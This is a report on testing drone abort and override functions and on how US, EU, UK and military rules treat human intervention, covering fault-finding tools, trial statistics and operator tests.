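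Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, focused on sensor failures close to mode changes, because programmers often write the response to a failure with one mode in mind. Their tool found ten new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, and developers had confirmed two of them when the paper appeared. It also found all five known bugs that the researchers had reinserted.

One of the new bugs appeared when motion sensors failed as ArduPilot was about to touch down after a return. The failsafe abandoned the landing and tried to fly home using GPS height, which is too imprecise so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. The landing lasted less than 4 s of an 80 s flight, so injecting failures at random moments would have taken nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of exposing the bug. Taylor and colleagues found it in an hour. With one of the reinserted PX4 bugs, the drone could handle either the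 loss of GPS or a low battery, but flew away when both happened.

More recent tools have found aborts that change the mode but not the drone's movement. *RouthSearch* (2025) searches the settings that tune the control loops, and reports several bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. With badly chosen settings, ArduPilot's Brake mode, which should stop the drone as quickly as possible, instead made it circle endlessly. The pilot could not correct this with the sticks, because Brake mode ignores them.

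The tests by Chambers and colleagues produced 77 failed runs, caused by eight real faults and three mistakes in the test rules. One fault made the drone ignore a command to land while it was hovering. After 18 months, thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights, the developers of *Drone Response* had independently found only one of the eight faults. Chambers and colleagues call the developers' testing robust by conventional standards, but conclude that it was poor at exposing faults in changes of mode or state.

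The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults in flight. Four recurred, including one in which the drone switched rapidly between landing and resuming its mission until the pilot stepped in to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur involved geofences. The simulated drone had ignored a takeover after crossing the fence, but the real one obeyed. The researchers did not test the remaining two faults in flight, because one could have caused a crash and the other needed GPS conditions that they could not control.

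Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, use AI agents to search for faults without a fixed list of rules. One agent reads the parts of the autopilot's code that a command affects and proposes a fault. A second writes and runs a simulated flight to trigger it, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour. The agents proposed 428 faults. The system set aside 235 of them because a simulator could not confirm or rule them out without hardware such as a camera mount or winch. Two experts then removed the remaining false alarms and duplicates, which left 105 new faults in PX4 and ArduPilot.

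The most worrying of these faults for an operator is in PX4's pause command. If two parts of the software update in the wrong order, the mode changes to Hold but the drone keeps flying to its next waypoint. The heartbeat then reports Hold, so an operator who relies on it will wrongly believe the drone has paused. A test has to measure whether the drone slows down, and the ground station should warn the operator if it does not. In another fault, PX4 accepts a new home point inside a no-fly zone, and a later Return command takes the drone there.

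Fault counts do not show which tool is best, because the researchers tested different software versions and counted different things. Liang and colleagues argue that earlier tools could not have found the kinds of fault they found, but they infer this from how those tools work and did not run them on the same code. Their log checker missed 6 of 25 known faults in a separate trial, so there are probably more than 105 to find.

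### What a run of successes proves

Testers need trials that resemble real use to measure how often aborts fail, because searching for faults does not give a failure rate. If each abort fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this bound, n successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

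| Aborts with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than one abort in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes aborts seem more reliable than they are. The late takeovers during take-off worked in all 20 runs, but their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

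At 80 s each, 3,000 simulated aborts take less than three days, but they are rarely independent. Rerunning identical code with identical inputs usually gives the same answer, so 3,000 copies of one test provide little more evidence than one. Varying the inputs helps, but trials that share a map, a wind pattern or a sensor model still tend to succeed or fail together. If they come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, n trials are worth roughly:

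n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 30 groups of 100 trials and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 275 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

The trials may also be unrepresentative. A simulator leaves out any condition that its developers did not think of, such as the cloud reflections that caused false readings in WK006's altimeters. An overall failure rate can also conceal a higher rate in a critical phase. If testers order 3,000 aborts at random times during 80 s flights, only about 150 fall in the last 4 s. Even if all 150 succeed, they limit the failure rate during those seconds only to 2%, which is 20 times the overall bound. The designer should set a separate target for each critical phase.

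Fault-finding tests have the opposite bias. The 77 failures in 11,160 runs (0.7%) do not show how often the drone would fail in service, because the researchers chose conditions likely to cause trouble.

### Operators who do not expect to intervene

An abort that works every time in these tests can still fail in use because the operator does not order it. *HIFuzz* describes a 2023 test flight in which a drone crossed a geofence and climbed to 734 ft, above the legal limit of 400 ft. Nobody had set a response to crossing the geofence. The pilot, who normally only supervised, had left the throttle above its neutral position, lost track of where the drone was going and acted too late.

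In *HIFuzz*, the team first runs tests with simulated operators, then chooses a small number to repeat with real people and simulated drones. From these, it selects the ones safe enough to fly in a safety review. This avoids wasting people's time and exposing them to avoidable danger. However, a mobile app tells the participants what to do and when, and in the later flights by Chambers and colleagues, a second person told the pilot when to change mode. Because participants are prompted, such tests show whether a command works and whether the controls make sense, but not whether a bored operator would notice the problem.

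Testing how people respond to an unexpected fault takes long, routine sessions, some with no fault at all. Participants should agree beforehand that faults may occur, without knowing which ones or when. The tester records when each person notices the fault, what they do first and whether that is the right response. Only the first fault is a full surprise, because people watch more closely afterwards. Most of these sessions should take place in a simulator. In flight, a second pilot who knows the plan has to be ready to take over.

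Tests of how operators respond to unexpected emergencies are always small, because each person can be properly surprised only once. Showing a failure rate below 5% would require about 60 operators, all responding correctly. No affordable study can show that operators miss fewer than one emergency in 1,000, and some operators have taken far longer to respond than designers assume. The drone therefore has to remain safe when its operator does nothing, which the same sessions can also test.

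### Repeating tests after an update

An update can remove a protection that earlier tests covered. *PGFuzz* found an example in PX4, which has a setting for how long the drone waits after losing GPS before its failsafe acts. Version 1.7.4 forced this setting into a valid range, but by version 1.9 developers had removed the check while updating the failsafe code. With a negative value, the failsafe no longer acted while the drone was circling or flying to a destination, and in simulation the drone strayed up to 70 m from its route. The failsafe still worked in a hover, so a quick retest in that mode would have passed.

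Changes can come too often for people to repeat the tests by hand. In 18 months, the developers of *Drone Response* made 889 changes to its main version, and 147 of them, about two a week, mentioned a mode or state. After each such change, the example drone's team should automatically rerun all 1,350 combinations and every test that has ever exposed a fault. Before each release, the team should also repeat the tests on the flight computer and the pairwise set in flight.

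New settings also need repeat tests, because settings alone triggered 120 of the 156 faults that Kim and colleagues found. ArduPilot's developers told them that users were responsible for choosing safe values, and that checking every setting on board could use too much of a small processor's memory. The ground station has plenty of memory, so it can check the values before sending them to the drone.

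The 3,000 successful aborts were also performed on the old version. The team can use them as evidence for the new version only if it can show that the update does not affect aborts, which is difficult when the update involves timing or shared data.

### Pass criteria and records

The team should write its pass criteria before the tests start. These would suit the example drone:

| Test | What counts as a pass |
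|---|---|
| All 1,350 combinations in simulation | The drone enters the mode in the priority table and moves as that mode requires |
| 3,000 simulated aborts in varied conditions, with extra trials in take-off and landing | No failures |
| All 30 pairs of mode and request on the flight computer, under heavy processor load | Every accepted abort takes effect within 0.1 s |
| 30 pairwise tests in segregated flight | The drone responds as it did in simulation, or the team can explain the difference |
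| 20 holds from cruise speed in segregated flight | The drone stops within 39 m of where the command reached it, plus an allowance for position error |
| Termination at the far edge of the flying area, with the flight controller disabled | The motors stop every time |
| Surprise faults with 60 operators in a simulator | The drone avoids every hazard, including when the operator does not respond |

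A failed test should still count if it passes when the team repeats it. The early takeover fault in *Drone Response* appeared in only 65% of runs at medium delays, so a team that retried each failed test once would have dismissed some of the failures as glitches. After any failure, testing should stop until someone finds the cause, and the count of successful aborts should restart after the repair.

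An assessor should ask for:

- the software version, settings and hardware used in each test, to compare with the drone that will fly
- the pass criteria, with evidence that the team wrote them before it saw the results
- every failed or invalid test, including those in which the drone never reached the intended mode or phase, since these add nothing to coverage
- logs that contain the time of each command, the reported mode and the drone's measured movement
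- the combinations that the team left out, with reasons
- a list of what the simulator does not model, and a comparison of the same tests in simulation and in flight
- what the operators knew before each session
- every change since the tests, and which tests the team repeated afterwards

The assessor can also pick a few tests from the logs and ask the team to rerun them on the current software, with the commands sent a second earlier or later.

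## What regulators and military authorities require

An approver compares the test records with legal texts, only some of which are binding. Operators must follow binding rules. An accepted means of compliance is one recognised way to satisfy a rule, but an applicant may offer another that is equally safe. A proposed rule is not yet binding, but a manufacturer may have to start designing for it years before it takes effect.

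### The United States: intervening without a stick

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation for aircraft under 55 lb (25 kg). The remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft, so even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a control link, according to the National Academies. A pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver.

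Part 108, which the FAA proposed on 7 August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would replace the remote pilot with a "flight coordinator", who would need no pilot certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says coordinators would oversee flights directly and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". But the proposal's preamble, quoted in DroneXL (2025), rules out designs that rely on manual control through a stick, throttle or joystick. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changes of speed, altitude and heading.

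The FAA reasons that the safety of these aircraft depends more on their technology than on a person's flying skill. According to the Pilot Institute, a training company, the aircraft itself would have to remain stable in normal and abnormal conditions. The FAA's fact sheet lists a coordinator as a requirement for certificated operators, who fly the higher-risk missions, but DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. Under that reading, an aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted instructions that didn't require a coordinator.

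The proposal sets no single limit on drones per person. The manufacturer would state the ratio in its instructions, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. According to Autonomy Global (2025), coordinators may also supervise only as many aircraft as they can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. Emergencies are the harder condition to meet, but the ban on control sticks helps because a coordinator can order 20 drones to hold in the time it takes to steer one.

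Under this proposal, the example drone could keep MISSION, HOLD, RETURN and LAND, but it would lose MANUAL in its present form. This would matter little in most emergencies, because a HOLD button stops the drone in the same distance as a centred stick, and a heading command could send it to the river bank before its battery ran out. It would matter most when the drone loses its position fix, because an operator with a stick can hold the drone roughly in place by eye, whereas a drone landing by itself drifts with the wind.

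The accidents support both sides. At Lydd, a pilot with a manual controller saved an aircraft whose engines had stopped, while at Nogales, a pilot switched to a different set of manual controls and shut down the engine with one of them.

### What operators and critics want changed

The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), many operators argued that it removes human intervention as a safeguard and would ground existing flights that depend on skilled pilots. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, says the rule would exclude even its automated docking stations, because their software still lets a pilot take over. DJI has a commercial interest, and a separate clause on the country of manufacture would exclude its drones anyway. But it is right about police and inspection work, since those flights often switch between automatic and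 manual control.

American companies have raised similar objections. DroneUp, a drone operator, opposes removing the remote pilot and wants more thorough training for whoever takes the role. Drone U's *Part 108* recommends keeping a manual override for degraded conditions. DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that keeps most of Part 108 but adds a track for low-risk flights, with a certificated pilot always in the loop.

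Operators of large fleets want fewer limits on automation. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that they object that the FAA's draft rule allows one supervisor for many drones in some cases but requires one per drone in others, even when the drones are equally autonomous. Some already run hundreds of drones from a central site under waivers. These operators and the defenders of manual control mostly have different work in mind. A delivery drone that meets a problem can usually land or turn back, while an inspection drone may be a metre from a bridge.

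According to the law firm Adams and Reese, the FAA's proposal for crewed light-sport aircraft with simplified controls also removes direct control of the flaps, rudder and engine, but it requires a way for the pilot to discontinue the flight quickly and safely, with a guard against accidental use. A similar explicit requirement would suit Part 108, because it would guarantee the coordinator a way to abort without reopening the debate over manual controls.

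Under a less controversial part of the proposal, operators would report their total flight hours, unplanned landings, and losses of control or communication. This would help engineers because the FAA could calculate the hourly rate of these events, which Australia's 55 reports of data-link problems could not show.

Part 108 is still not law. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, until 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, and in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still going on the day after the deadline. The FAA had reopened comments in January, but only on right-of-way and on how aircraft detect each other electronically. Designers cannot know whether the final rule keeps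 the restriction on manual control until it is published.

### Europe and the United Kingdom: proving that the drone stays in its area

The EU's Regulation 2019/947 is binding, and the UK kept it in amended form after leaving the EU. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not allow such flights in the "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation. In the "specific" category, which covers most flights beyond the pilot's sight, an authority may approve them if the operator has properly allocated the duties that a remote pilot would otherwise have.

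Applicants in the specific category usually make their case with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. EASA accepts it as a means of compliance, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority has used its own version since April 2025. For the example drone, the main steps of SORA 2.5 go as follows:

1. The applicant finds the ground risk class. A drone no more than 1 m across and no faster than 25 m/s, over an area with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, is in class 4. Measures such as keeping people away can lower this.
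2. The applicant finds the air risk class. Low-level airspace over the countryside, away from airports, is normally in the second lowest of four classes.
3. The two classes together give an assurance level from I to VI. Here it is III, which corresponds to no more than one loss of control in 1,000 flight hours.
4. The applicant finds how reliably the drone must stay in its area, which SORA calls containment.
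5. The assurance level determines how strictly the applicant must meet a list of safety objectives, including protection against operator error and a suitable control interface.

The drone would have to fly for about 3,000 hours without a loss of control, or 6,000 half-hour flights, to demonstrate the rate in step 3 through flight testing alone. An applicant can rely on design analysis and recognised standards instead.

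Containment concerns people outside the planned area. The drone has an operational volume, which includes room to correct a deviation. Around that volume is a ground risk buffer, where the drone may fall. The adjacent area extends beyond the buffer for the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km. The example drone flies 2.7 km in that time, so the minimum applies. A town or a large outdoor crowd within that distance can raise the containment requirement from low to medium or high, even though the drone is not supposed to fly there.

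At the low level, no probable failure may take the drone out of its operational volume, and if the drone does leave, the crew or the aircraft must end the flight immediately. The simplest permitted buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground. At a height of 60 m, a 60 m buffer covers the 52 m that the example drone travels horizontally as it falls in still air, but not the 70 m it travels with a 5 m/s tailwind. A designer should therefore calculate how far the drone would travel as it falls, even where the simple rule is acceptable.

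The higher levels also require that no single failure, on the drone or in an outside system that supports it, can carry the aircraft beyond the buffer. Alauda's kill switch would probably not have met this requirement because it shared a box with the flight controller. The example drone's termination system could also fail to meet it if all three of its position sources used satellites. The designer would need sources that do not depend on satellites, or a rule that ends the flight when satellite positions become unreliable.

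A separate product regulation, 2019/945, requires drones used in the EU's two standard scenarios, which let operators fly after making a declaration, to give the remote pilot a way to terminate the flight. The termination system must be reliable, predictable and independent of the automatic flight control system. It must force the drone down and prevent it from moving horizontally under power.

SORA requires stronger evidence as the risk increases. At low assurance, the applicant declares that the drone meets the requirement. At medium assurance, the applicant supplies supporting evidence such as test results, and at high assurance, a competent third party checks the claim. This saves effort on low-risk flights but relies on the applicant's honesty and competence. The Goodwood accident, which predates the UK's version of SORA, shows how that reliance can fail. The AAIB found that several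 statements in Alauda's safety case were untrue, and that the Civil Aviation Authority had approved the flight without inspecting the aircraft.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. As appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The example drone's HOLD command is close to a literal stop button.

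The article does not apply directly to the software that flies a civil drone. The Act treats products covered by certain existing safety laws separately, and those laws include the EU's main aviation regulation as far as it covers unmanned aircraft. When AI is high-risk because it is a safety component of such a product, most of the Act's requirements do not bind the manufacturer. Instead, EU rule-makers must take those requirements, including the one on human oversight, into account when they write aviation rules for such AI.

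The phrase "take into account" allows for an aircraft that makes itself safe without a stop command, although the rule-makers would have to explain how that achieves the purpose of Article 14. The Act can still apply directly to other software on board. For example, a system that identifies people from the drone's video may be high-risk because of its use. The Act excludes AI that serves only military purposes.

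EASA began to fill this gap in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal on trustworthy AI. It sets out what developers would have to show about their data, their training process and the way people work with the system. It covers the first two of EASA's three levels of AI, in which the AI assists a person or works with one as a team. It excludes the third level, in which people have little or no authority over the system.

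Under this division, a working override counts in a drone's favor, because an operator who can take over at any time has more authority than one who only answers alerts. But an override alone would not bring the example drone within the scheme, because EASA's 2024 concept paper, on which the proposal builds, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to later work. A mission policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator would therefore still need its own safety case, probably built around a runtime monitor.

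### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 binds the US Department of Defense. It concerns the use of force and does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a military inspection drone. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive uses "semi-autonomous" more narrowly than engineers who write about flight do. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, however much of the flying it does itself. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can terminate an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

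Three provisions resemble the abort rules for a civil drone:

- Terminating an engagement: a weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.
- Switching off: the interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. For weapons that use AI, the department's principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.
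- Losing the link: a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not respond to lost or degraded communications by selecting and engaging new targets on its own.

The lost-link provision does not forbid an attack on a target that an operator selected before the link failed. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons that nobody can override, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before fielding. The reviewers must be satisfied with the design, testing and legal position.

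American test ranges share a stricter standard for flight termination systems, RCC 319, which sets a reliability goal of 0.999 at 95% confidence for the airborne part. Demonstrating that through whole-system tests alone would require about 3,000 successes in a row. In practice, the ranges look for duplicated parts and demanding tests of each component.

Supporters of the directive's flexible wording argue that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon. A ship's defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch objects that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and prefers a standard of "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants legal limits, including requirements for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time.

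International rules may eventually settle part of this dispute. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to produce a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had wanted a slower process that would end in a nonbinding agreement. For now, the decision imposes no duty on weapon designers.

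### Must a person always be able to intervene?

| Text | Status | Must a person be able to intervene? | What the system must do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Binding | Yes | Nothing specific |
| US Part 108 | Proposal | Usually, but only with simple commands | Stay stable and follow a lost-link procedure |
| EU and UK drone regulations | Binding | Not in the specific category, if the authority approves | Whatever the authorisation requires |
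| SORA | Accepted means of compliance | Not at every moment | Stay in its area, at a level of reliability that depends on the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but only indirectly for the software that flies a drone | Yes, as appropriate to the system | Reach a safe state when stopped |
| EASA's AI proposal | Proposal | Yes, for the kinds of AI it covers | Perform as its developer has shown it will |
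| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US Department of Defense | Not always, but most exceptions need senior approval | Terminate or ask for input when it cannot keep to its limits |
| UN process | Drafting about to begin | Undecided | Undecided |

Radio links fail, so no law can guarantee that an operator can always intervene. Every drone that flies beyond its operator's sight needs a safe automatic response for when the link is lost. The regimes differ over whether that response can also replace the operator while the link still works.

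The case for relying on automation is strongest for dangers that develop quickly. A drone at cruise speed travels 90 m during a human takeover, so a rule that required a human override but not automatic braking would offer little protection from a mast 60 m ahead.

Automation's weakness is that it responds only to dangers it can recognise. WK006's software did not detect that it had wrongly registered a landing, but a well-informed crew could still have aborted the approach. A human operator is a defence against errors the designer did not foresee, and no containment test can rule out such errors.

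This is a good reason to require an abort command whenever a link exists, but a weaker reason to require manual steering. Holding, landing or returning will deal with most unexpected situations, and these commands give the operator fewer ways to make things worse. Manual steering is justified where those responses are dangerous, as they can be under a bridge or after the drone loses its position fix. A rule could require applicants to identify such cases and provide manual control for them, which would address the inspection companies' main objection to Part 108 without requiring manual control for every delivery drone.

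A civil drone that loses its link can usually fly home or land safely. A weapon that loses its link may cause harm even if it completes its task correctly, because it may still reach the target its operator chose ten minutes earlier after a bus has stopped beside it. The directive prevents the weapon from choosing a new target, but nobody can then call off the attack on the original one.
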